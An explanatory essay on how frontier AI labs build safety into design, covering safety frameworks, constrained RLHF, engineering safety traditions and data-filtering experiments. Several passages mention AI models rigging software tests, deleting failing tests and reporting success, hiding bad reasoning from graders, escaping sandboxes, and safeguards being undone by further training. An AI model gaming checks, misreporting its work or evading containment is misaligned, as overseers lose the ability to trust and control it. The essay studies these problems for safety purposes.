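# Research-first engineering and safety as a design constraint in frontier AI labs

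## What is a frontier AI lab, and what does research-first mean?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (part of Google's parent company, Alphabet) are the best-known examples, and Meta and xAI also train such models. All of them are businesses with products, so the word "lab" is partly a leftover from earlier years. It still fits because nobody can specify a large model in advance the way an engineer specifies a bridge, so staff have to train it and then find out by experiment what it can do.

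In a research-first culture, research questions and experiments determine the engineering agenda, and engineers and researchers work on the same projects. An ordinary software company usually starts from a feature that customers want, while a research-first lab might start from the question of whether a model can learn to check its own proofs, and its engineers build whatever the experiment needs. Several labs also claim that safety shapes what they build from the start. Judging that claim requires knowing at which stages of a model's development people can still shape it.

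### From idea to release

Suppose a lab wants a model that handles long programming tasks. Researchers and research engineers (programmers who build and run experiments) start by training many small models, changing one thing at a time and keeping the changes whose benefit seems to grow with size. They can use small models to plan larger ones because of scaling laws. As a model gets more data and computation, its error in predicting text falls along a regular curve, which the team can extend to models it has not yet built. At this stage, almost every safety decision causes little delay. The team can leave texts on making pathogens out of the training data, or drop the project, and lose only a few weeks.

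A frontier lab knows very little about the model it is deciding on. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) attributes the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, mostly to about 250 times more computation. It also warns that large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes through sudden changes that nobody can predict.

Pretraining comes next. In this first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text and other data. Data teams collect and clean the material, infrastructure engineers keep thousands of chips running for weeks or months, and researchers watch the error curve for signs of trouble. Data choices are easy to change before the run starts but hard to undo afterward, because methods for making a trained model forget a subject are unreliable and the reliable fix is to train again. Staff can still cheaply test the copies of the model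 that they save during the run, and protect those copies from theft.

A model that has only been pretrained can continue almost any text in almost any voice, which is of limited use to a programmer. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, shapes how the model behaves. Post-training researchers do this work with paid contractors and with alignment researchers, who study how to make models do what people intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, a model does much of the comparing, guided by written principles. For programming, engineers also build practice tasks with automatic scoring.

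At this stage, the decisions that are easy to change concern what to reward. If the score depends only on whether the software tests pass, the model may learn to rig the tests. A researcher who notices this in the first week can rewrite the scoring rule, but by the tenth week the model already rigs tests habitually. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that some of the many ways of fine-tuning models probably have "surprising unintended consequences".

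Evaluation teams then test the nearly finished model, though many labs also test earlier versions. Capability tests measure what the model can do, such as whether it can help a beginner break into a network. Safety tests measure how it behaves when someone asks, tempts or tricks it into doing something unsafe. Many of the tricks come from red teams, people who attack the model on purpose. At this stage the lab can still easily add a filter or restrict access, but changing what the model has learned takes much more work, and there is often already a launch date.

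Lab staff often use the model before anyone else does. This internal deployment may give a programming model access to the company's code, and perhaps to the machines that will train its successor. Security engineers can decide with little effort which systems the model can reach, what to log, and which actions need a person's approval. A lab can also keep a model at this stage for a while before releasing it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and prioritized safety research over public deployment. Anthropic says it began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

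At public release, responsibility passes to product engineers, lawyers, policy staff and the teams that watch for abuse. They can reserve risky abilities for vetted customers, ban accounts, tighten filters, or withdraw the model from the company's servers. The lab loses most of these options if it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then copy and alter the model.

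A team has the most freedom to shape its model early on, when it knows least about it, and changes become harder as it learns more. OpenAI's response is iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive systems so that the company and society can learn from each. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) traces the strategy to the company's worry about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a worry Altman now calls misplaced. Learning through deployment exposes people to risk, which seems a fair trade where harms are small and reversible, but a much worse one where a single failure could be catastrophic.

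### Safeguards, frameworks and habits

A safeguard is a measure that limits harm from a model, such as training it to refuse to explain how to grow anthrax, filtering requests or restricting access.

A compliance layer is the safety work that staff do on a largely finished system to meet a rule, pass a review or permit a release. For example, a team might receive the programming model two weeks before launch and add a filter so that a release committee will approve it. A team might also add the same filter to meet a design constraint, a requirement for every acceptable design that the team accepted before training anything. An outsider who sees only the filter cannot tell why the team added it.

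A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to deploy a model above it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced those risks. The "Critical" threshold is for capabilities that could open a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards for these during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In biology, High roughly means that a model can help a novice make a known threat, and Critical means that it can help an expert make a new and highly dangerous one.

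METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and so has a stake in it. The December 2025 edition of its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), covered twelve companies. Nine had written down conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The policies began as voluntary documents, but California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. This gives labs another reason to do safety work, whether or not they would have chosen to do it.

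A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. The lab writes the card itself and decides most of what goes in, but a card can still include uncomfortable findings. In its card for deep research, a research agent from early 2025, OpenAI judged that versions without safeguards were on the verge of giving novices real help with known biological threats, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

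Documents that describe an organisation's procedures are poor evidence of its safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that shape how its people treat hazards, warnings and errors. For example, an engineer might discover, the evening before a launch, that a colleague ran an important test on the wrong copy of the model. Two companies could have the same framework and equally thorough system cards, yet at one she would report the error and expect thanks, while at the other she would say nothing because she has learned that such reports are ignored.

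### Three meanings of "safety"

People at these companies use "safety" to mean at least three things. The first is preventing misuse, such as a criminal asking the programming model for ransomware. The second is making the model behave as intended. If a user asks it to fix a bug, for example, it should fix the bug rather than delete the failing test and report success. The third is containing the model during development, so that a half-trained system with access to tools cannot leave its sandbox (an isolated computer environment) or damage the company's machines.

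Early statements about AI safety tended to focus on making systems behave as intended. Clark (2018), testifying to the US House of Representatives for OpenAI, described AI safety as essentially the study of how to keep increasingly powerful systems predictable and interpretable. The companies' safety frameworks focus more on misuse. In METR's December 2025 table, all twelve companies cover some form of misuse, typically help with weapons or cyberattacks, but only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI list misalignment or loss of control by name. Several others cover automated AI research, which overlaps with both.

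Work on one safety job can leave the others untouched. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't stop a model from tampering with its own test scores, and a perfectly obedient model will help a criminal who asks it to. So when a lab reports that it has spent more on safety, readers learn little unless they know which job the money funded.

### Where the two ideas came from

DeepMind began as a research company in 2010. Co-founder Demis Hassabis recalled in a Stanford conversation, introduced by McDowell (2026), that its business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In practice, this meant trying to build a program that could learn Pong from about 20,000 raw pixels on the screen, without being told where the ball was. For two to six months, by Hassabis's estimate, the program could not win a single point, while a couple of million dollars of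 funding ran down. Then it scored, and soon it was winning games. Similar methods later led to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and some of the same ideas went into AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins.

DeepMind built a Pong player without any customer asking for one. The company chose problems for what they might reveal about learning, and its engineers built what the experiments needed. Hassabis calls the work an "engineering science". By the end of the decade DeepMind was publishing hundreds of papers a year, and Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, presented commercial partnerships as growing out of maturing research. He listed ethics and safety research among the backgrounds from which the company recruited.

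OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, it gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019, when it created a company that could take investors' money, OpenAI still said it was working only on new AI technologies, not commercial products. It had about 100 people at the time, with capabilities and safety as separate areas.

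OpenAI's 2018 Charter linked safety to technical leadership. The company's aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe, but argued that policy and safety advocacy would be insufficient unless OpenAI was also at the cutting edge of capabilities. It feared a race late in AGI's development that left no time for precautions. OpenAI therefore promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

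Anthropic, whose founders included members of the team behind GPT-3, made safety research on frontier systems its reason for existing. It said in a 2023 essay that this research needs an institution that can both work with large models and put safety first.

These are all the companies' own accounts, which also serve to recruit staff and reassure the public, and some of the promises have not lasted. When Hassabis joined Google, he obtained a pledge that it would never use DeepMind's AI for military purposes, but that pledge no longer stands, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Altman's 2026 principles do not repeat the offer to stop and assist, though he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before continuing. Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman in August, according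 to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive.

### Why study safety on the strongest models?

Anthropic gives several reasons for doing safety research on frontier models. The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, in which case researchers could not study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods work only with capable models. In debate, for example, copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and weak models argue too badly for the judge to learn much. Researchers also need to see how well safety methods work as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from studying them.

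Anthropic adds that work on a model's internals, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning requires developing the model in-house, so renting access to somebody else's is not enough.

The strength of this argument depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, and Anthropic admits that it does not know. If existing techniques are nearly sufficient, research at the frontier adds little protection. If no technique can work, labs should gather proof of that and stop, and every stronger model they build in the meantime adds danger. The argument is strongest if the difficulty is somewhere in between, where a lot of scientific and engineering effort could succeed. Anthropic says its research could have the most impact in that case.

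Critics, many of them from within the AI safety community, reply that a lab cannot study the strongest models without building them, and that building them brings the danger closer. They point out that safety techniques often improve the product, as RLHF did when it made chatbots marketable. Developers trying to improve a dangerous skill can use a safety evaluation of that skill as a target, and understanding a model's internals may suggest ways to make it more efficient. Far more money goes into making models powerful than into making them safe, so on this view a safety researcher at a lab mostly lends respectability to the work of making models more powerful.

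GPT-3 is an example from Anthropic's own history. According to a footnote in Anthropic's essay, the team behind GPT-3 was motivated by the scaling laws but also wanted AIs that could read and write, since these would be easier to use in experiments on human values. This partly safety-minded project produced what Anthropic calls "arguably the first modern 'large' language model", and other companies went on to build many more.

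Anthropic acknowledges the trade-off and says it must make every effort to keep safety work from speeding up dangerous deployments. As evidence of restraint, it cites its delay in releasing Claude and its general practice of not publishing capabilities research. It also defends RLHF as the foundation for later safety methods and as a demonstration to other developers that such work is worthwhile. The delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because it ended when competitors had nearly caught up. Not pulling far ahead may keep a lab from leading a race, but it doesn't slow the race. By June 2026, Hassabis was calling the competitive environment the most ferocious in history and worrying about a "race to the bottom", much like the outcome OpenAI had feared in 2018.

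The case for access to frontier models seems sound for some safety research, but not all of it. Anthropic itself planned to study deception by deliberately training it into models too small to be dangerous, and its early successes in tracing the internals of language models were on small ones. The case for founding another company to build frontier models is much less secure, because it rests on a guess about how fast the other companies would have gone without it, and nobody has a good way to check that guess. The people who make the argument also have careers and shares that depend on it, which is a reason to want outside evidence, though it doesn't refute the argument.

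Even on its own terms, the argument holds only if a lab's safety research reaches its products. Anthropic wrote that doing safety research is not enough, and that a lab must also be able to put the results into real systems quickly. A lab that publishes its findings but ships products that don't use them adds to the race and gains little safety.

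## When is safety a design constraint rather than a final check?

A team that works under a design constraint rejects every design that breaks it, however useful that design might be. A team that treats safety as one goal among several may accept the same design if it is useful enough. Symbols make the difference exact. Let U stand for how useful a design is, R for how much risk it carries, and c for the most risk the team will accept. Under a constraint, the team's problem is to

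maximise U, subject to R ≤ c.

If safety is only one of the goals, the problem is to

maximise U − λR,

where λ (lambda) is a fixed weight, the number of points of usefulness the team will give up to avoid one point of risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a team building a programming model has three designs. In design A the model can use the whole internet, in B it can reach only a short list of approved sites, and in C it has no connection. The scores are imaginary, and the team will accept a risk of at most 3.

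| Design | Usefulness (U) | Risk (R) | U − 4R | 2.5U − 4R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 8 | 58 | 193 |
| B | 80 | 3 | 68 | 188 |
| C | 70 | 1 | 66 | 171 |

The limit rules out A, and the team picks B because it is more useful than C. A team that uses a weight of 4 also picks B, which scores highest, at 68. An outsider who saw only this decision couldn't tell which method a team had used.

Now suppose a competitor launches a strong product, and each point of usefulness becomes worth 2.5 times as much. With the same weight of 4, A now beats B by 193 to 188. A team under the constraint still picks B, because A's risk is still 8, above the limit of 3.

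The weighted team could have stayed with B by raising its weight. Before the launch, any weight between 2 and 5 led to B, and afterward only a weight between 5 and 12.5 would. So a constraint works like a weight that rises with the reward for breaking it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, which introduced practice environments for reinforcement learning, gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well, reckless driving may be the best policy. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine until the car meets it.

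A constraint is binding if it changes the decision, so that the team gives up something desirable to meet it. The limit of 3 is binding here, because without it a team that cared only about usefulness would pick A. Meeting the limit means giving up 10 points of usefulness at first, and the equivalent of 25 after the competitor's launch. A limit of 10 would be slack, since every design meets it and the team would choose A anyway. Economists call the usefulness a team would gain for each extra point of risk allowed the constraint's shadow price, which is zero when the constraint is slack. Averaged over the step from B to A, the shadow price is 10 divided by 5, or 2, and it rises to 5 after the launch.

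A limit of 3 rules out a design with a risk of 3.1 even if it would cure a disease, and if no design gets below 3, the team builds nothing. A weight on risk avoids both problems and is probably better for minor harms such as rude replies. The case for a limit is strongest when the harm is irreversible, or when the people choosing the weight profit from usefulness while strangers bear the risk. Frontier labs face that situation with engineered pathogens.

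People also choose the limit. A manager who wants A can raise c from 3 to 8, and the team can then build A and truthfully report that it met its constraint. So it matters who can change the limit and how easily.

### Two engineering traditions

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, who studies safety engineering at MIT, argued that accidents happen when nobody adequately enforces the constraints that keep a system safe. Engineers had usually described an accident as a chain of events in which some part or person failed.

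One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave everything as it was and sound an alarm after any fault. When a signal indicated low oil in a gearbox, the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and held the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component had worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have helped. The design lacked the constraint that water must flow whenever catalyst does, which would have required the program to always open the water valve first.

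Leveson applies the same idea to companies and governments. Legislators constrain companies, managers constrain engineers, and each level needs reports from the one below to know whether its constraints are holding. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had raised concerns about how its O-ring seals behaved in cold weather, but the launch reviews did not address those concerns adequately. Twenty years after introducing her accident model, Leveson was still urging engineers to shift their attention from preventing component failures to enforcing constraints on behaviour in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024).

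Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, wanted to remove hazards so that there would be less to control. He set out the idea in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" (CEP, 2012). Engineers usually designed a plant, identified its hazards and then added protective equipment. Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* recommended changing the design so that the plant used less of a dangerous substance, replaced it with a safer one, kept it in a less dangerous form, or did without the hazardous equipment.

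Two disasters supported Kletz's case. The plant that exploded at Flixborough in 1974 held large amounts of hot, flammable liquid because only a little of it reacted on each pass and the rest had to be recirculated. The chemical that leaked at Bhopal ten years later was an intermediate product that was convenient but not essential to store, and many companies drastically cut their stocks afterward. Kletz also distinguished degrees of protection against fire. Somebody or something has to turn on a water spray, and insulation can fall off, but a material that can't burn needs neither.

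Leaving texts about pathogens out of a model's training data is a Kletz-style measure. Requiring a person's approval before the model can access the network is closer to Leveson's approach, because someone has to keep enforcing that rule.

Inherently safer designs spread slowly even when they saved money. Higee, a compact rotating device, could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment, yet few companies bought any. Distillation was a small part of most projects' budgets, and project engineers didn't want to risk a delay for a small saving. Kletz added that companies organised around separate businesses might have no central department able to pay for a trial.

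### A constraint inside training

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023) built a constraint into the training of a language model. Ordinary RLHF relies on people's overall preferences between answers, which are awkward to give when someone asks how to become a serial killer, because a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. The researchers instead had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately and label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Workers also agreed with each other more often when the questions were separate, 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% for a single overall preference.

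The team used these judgments to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Ideally, training would maximise reward while keeping the cost of every possible answer at or below zero. That is very hard to guarantee, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. Many other researchers have made the same compromise, according to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025).

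Training then alternates between two steps. In the first, the language model changes to increase

reward − λ × cost.

In the second, λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when the model is within it. This λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, plays the same role as the adjustable collision fine. Maximising reward under a safety constraint was already a popular approach in reinforcement learning for other kinds of system (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). The Peking team believed it was the first to combine this approach with RLHF.

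After three rounds of training, the share of answers to the team's test prompts that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. These figures overstate the multiplier's effect, because the starting model, Alpaca-7B, was small and chosen partly because it gave plenty of harmful answers, and red teams supplied new attacks to train on from the second round onward. The team's comparison of the multiplier with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, is a better test. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable one, with GPT-4 as the judge.

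A limit on the average harm score still allows rare disasters. If 999 answers each score −1, a single answer can score 900 and the average will still be below zero. Such a constraint suits frequent, moderate harms like insults much better than harms where even one answer is too many, such as a working recipe for a weapon.

### Three tests

The formula does not have to be applied early in development. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same mathematics to a finished model without changing its weights. The method estimates λ, which the paper calls a "shadow price for harmfulness", from a small set of prompts. In the simplest version, the model then writes several answers, and the method selects the one with the highest reward after subtracting λ times the cost. If the model already meets the limit, λ is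 zero. This constrains the system's answers, but it had no influence on how the model was built.

To judge whether safety shaped a design, then, an outsider needs evidence about how the team worked. Three tests follow from the worked example.

To be a design constraint, a safety requirement has to act early, because it can rule out option A only while options B and C are still available. Once the team has spent months training A, switching to B may mean starting again, and the realistic choice is between shipping A as it is and adding something to it.

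Safety is a design constraint when a safety problem can stop work, however useful that work would be. In a company, that means somebody can halt a training run or a launch, and the manager who wants it to go ahead can't simply overrule them.

A binding safety constraint leads to visible sacrifices, such as a missed date, a missing feature or a lost customer. A constraint that has required no sacrifice may still be sincere, since safety may not yet have conflicted with other goals, but nobody knows yet whether it would hold. Even a real sacrifice is weaker evidence than it seems, because the weighted team also chose B over the more useful A when competition was mild. Sacrifices under heavy competition are better evidence, because that is when the two methods lead to different choices.

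### Four hard cases

Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data passes the first test for a design constraint, since the team has to do it before pretraining. It also removes text about pathogens that would help a model with vaccine research. Whether it can stop work depends on the lab. Filtering is a design constraint at a company that delays the run until the filter is good enough, but not at one that starts on schedule with whatever the filter has caught by then. Either company would still need experiments to measure how much protection the filtering gives.

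A filter that a team adds at release usually fails the first test because the model already has the dangerous skill. The filter is like protective equipment for a plant that, like Flixborough, already holds hot liquid. It may still pass the other two tests if a committee would refuse to launch without it and it blocks enough harmless requests to annoy customers. The result changes if the team made the filter a requirement before training and reserved time and computing power for it.

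Release thresholds state the limit c in words. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, safety frameworks exist to keep risks "at an acceptable level", and evaluations typically take place during training as well as before and after deployment. But if crossing a threshold has consequences only at release, the team can still train design A first. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers externally deployed models and some internal uses where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies earlier, during development. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause came after an unreleased model had accessed external systems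 during a test, so it is better evidence that OpenAI could stop work before a release than that it acted early.

The fourth case concerns models that write out their reasoning before they answer. During training, a lab can hide this reasoning from the automated grader that scores the answers. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to conceal bad reasoning instead of giving it up, which makes problems harder for people to notice. This rule applies early and has a drawback, because a grader that could read the reasoning would catch some cheating directly. The second test becomes hard when a lab discovers, halfway through an expensive run, that its grader has been reading the reasoning by mistake. If the lab treats the rule as a constraint, it has to consider discarding that part of the run, even though customers would probably never notice and the lab has little commercial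 reason to discard it.

### Can anyone specify or measure the limit?

The worked example is too easy because it supplies R as a number, which nobody can do with much confidence for a frontier model. Imbue, a company that develops AI agents, writes in *Our approach to safety* that bridges, planes and nuclear reactors are safe because engineers designed them that way from the ground up. It adds that designing this way requires understanding the principles behind every component, and that the field has no strong theory of how deep learning works.

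Scores meant to measure harm can be far off. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested the Safe RLHF cost model on an answer telling a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. The answer scored 0.80, well into the unsafe range. A refusal to help someone steal government data scored 0.70, apparently because it contained words like "dangerous". Pandit and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training by comparison, which can push a harmless answer into the unsafe range because it looks worse than an even safer one. The examples are hard to dismiss, although *Certifiable Safe RLHF* promotes a rival method whose constraint also holds only on average.

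Careful people also choose the wrong measure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026) describes a model that American healthcare providers used to find high-risk patients. Its developers were already worried about bias, but they used past spending to estimate how ill people were. Black patients spend much less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Leveson describes a similar mistake in hardware. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators saw a signal that a valve had opened, but the signal only showed that power had reached the valve. A lab could make the same mistake by treating the completion of safety training as proof that a model's behaviour has changed.

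The worked example can also be used to estimate how much usefulness a team loses when it can't measure risk accurately. Suppose the team's risk scores could be wrong by 2 points either way. B's true risk might then be 5, so C is the only design sure to stay within the limit. Choosing C gives up another 10 points of usefulness, which the team could regain through research that made its measurements accurate. This gives a research-first lab a commercial reason to do safety research, as long as it really would choose C in the meantime.

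Despite the objection, a lab can still set constraints on things people can observe. The operators of Leveson's reactor could require water before catalyst without calculating the probability of an explosion. A lab can likewise check whether its grader saw the model's reasoning, or whether a half-trained model can reach the internet. It can't yet show that obeying such rules keeps the overall risk below a particular level, so it can claim to have built a model under constraints, but not to know how safe the model is.

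### Safe for what use?

Safety engineering normally begins by deciding what a machine is for, who will use it and where. In Leveson's terms, calling a valve safe is meaningless unless we know what plant it is in. A safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, also depends on context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". A general-purpose model has millions of contexts, which might include a nurse checking a dose and a criminal writing ransomware.

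Evidence from one context can mislead in another. Kroll and colleagues cite Boeing, which argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was acceptable because it had worked in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences, and fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues conclude that good scores on AI benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, are necessary but do not establish safety. Chittepu and colleagues raise a similar concern about the multiplier in training, cautioning that a weight they estimated on one set of prompts may not suit the prompts users actually send. Kroll and colleagues also complain that AI developers pay too little attention to inherently safe design.

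This objection is strongest against the claim that a model is safe in general, and weaker where the lab controls the context. A training run happens on the company's own machines, with known staff and connections, so a requirement that the model stay in its sandbox can be about as specific as a requirement for a reactor. Labs can also narrow how a model is used after training, by offering risky abilities only to vetted customers or by limiting which tools the model can operate. Each restriction removes some of the generality that makes the product valuable, so a company that accepts one has at least passed the third test.

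### Why keep the final check?

Early constraints rest on guesses about a model that doesn't exist yet, and some of those guesses will be wrong. Engineers in older industries have the same problem. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), some hazards inevitably come to light only in operation, through near misses and perhaps accidents. Kletz didn't promise "absolute and complete safety", and pointed out that Higee has more moving parts than the equipment it replaces. Dai and colleagues built their constraint into training but still wanted further checks before and after the model answers.

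Constraints also weaken with time. In the years before the Bhopal leak, managers cut costs by removing refrigeration, putting off maintenance and reducing the workforce. No single decision made the plant deadly, and a similar leak the year before had not been catastrophic. Leveson expects such drift wherever cost and productivity dominate decisions. A final check can catch it, but only if the reviewers examine the model itself, not just the paperwork.

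The response to a failed check matters more than the check's timing. Suppose the programming model breaks out of its sandbox in a test one week before launch. The team could block that escape route and launch on time, or delay the launch to find out what in the training encouraged the behaviour. If engineers expect their company to choose the delay, they have a good reason to look for escapes months earlier, when fixing them is easier.

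## Does safety built into training work better than safety added afterwards?

Researchers can test this by training models that differ only in when the safety work happened, then comparing how safe and how capable they are. These tests take a lot of computing, because changing an early stage means pretraining a new model. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took about 20,000 hours of H100 chip time. Those models had 6.9 billion parameters, orders of magnitude fewer than the largest commercial models. Most of the other experiments used even smaller models.

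### Tagging bad text from the start

Before 2023, nearly all work on aligning language models with people's preferences began after pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) began during pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters on about 3.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and tried to stop them from using offensive language, leaking personal information, or writing code that broke Python's style guide.

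An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the training data. In conditional training, the most successful of the five methods tested, researchers put a tag before each sentence to mark it as good or bad. The model still learned from the bad sentences, but as the kind of text that follows the bad tag. When later prompted with the good tag, the model produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

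For comparison, other models trained without tags until they had seen half or nine-tenths of the data, then trained with tags on the rest. Neither version caught up with the model trained with tags throughout. On leaking personal information, where a lower score is better, the model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013 and the one that switched halfway scored 0.0018. After ten rounds of hostile prompts, the model trained with tags throughout leaked as much as a model that switched late did after one round.

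The comparison favored late training in one respect, because it gave fine-tuning 10% or 50% of the training budget, while other projects had spent between 0.1% and 1.6%. But the early model also saw more tagged text, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of more feedback. The same scorers rated the training data and graded the results. Korbak and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, which labs rely on heavily, because their attempts at it did worse than simpler fine-tuning.

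### Suppressed or absent?

Many researchers suspect that post-training teaches a model not to use a dangerous ability but leaves the ability in place. Such a model is like a virologist who has promised not to tell anyone how to grow a dangerous virus. Filtering the pretraining data is an attempt to produce a model more like someone who never studied biology. Both people would refuse a stranger who asked for instructions, but only the virologist could be talked into giving them.

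If this explanation is right, a little more training, perhaps even on something unrelated, should bring back an ability that was only suppressed. A model that lacks the ability would have to be taught it from the beginning.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, or the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their filter searched every document for terms typical of research on hazardous biology. The strict version removed any document with at least two matches, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version, used late in training, had a small language model review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

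The researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, when guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a harder version in which a model couldn't compare the options. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

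To test safety added afterwards, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material. At first it worked about as well as filtering. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering did slightly better on the harder version, so a lab that looked only at ordinary test scores would have had no reason to build safety into training.

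The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further. Earlier studies had consistently undone post-training safeguards within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards lasted in the same experiment.

The result for harmless text is even better evidence for the explanation. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly restored the circuit-broken models' biology knowledge. The filtered models were trained on the same articles and learned nothing about the subject, so the articles can't have taught it to the circuit-broken models, which must have had the knowledge all along.

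O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get, and note that WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. Nobody has measured how much material a determined group would need.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents full of false biology to their training data, because Anthropic had shown on a small scale that training on invented documents could plant false beliefs in a model. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biology without giving them a coherent set of wrong beliefs.

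Later work supports the main finding. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), experiments have shown that undoing data filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing post-training safeguards. This durability matters most for models with published weights. For a model that stays on a company's servers, it matters mainly if someone steals the weights or the company lets customers fine-tune the model.

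### What filtering can't keep out

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered model a passage containing the answer to a question about hazardous biology, it performed about as well as an unfiltered model. Circuit breaking worked better in this test because it interfered with the model's use of the passage. Combining the two methods covered more cases than using either alone, but no combination withstood both retraining and supplied text.

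A model trained on filtered data may still find the removed material if it has web access. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find such material by searching gains little from having a model do it. That is reasonable when the material is one fact on one page, but less so when the model can read hundreds of papers and work out how they fit together.

Anthropic's experiment produced a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained a "medium" model from scratch. Its accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic reports this as a 33% reduction because it measures accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

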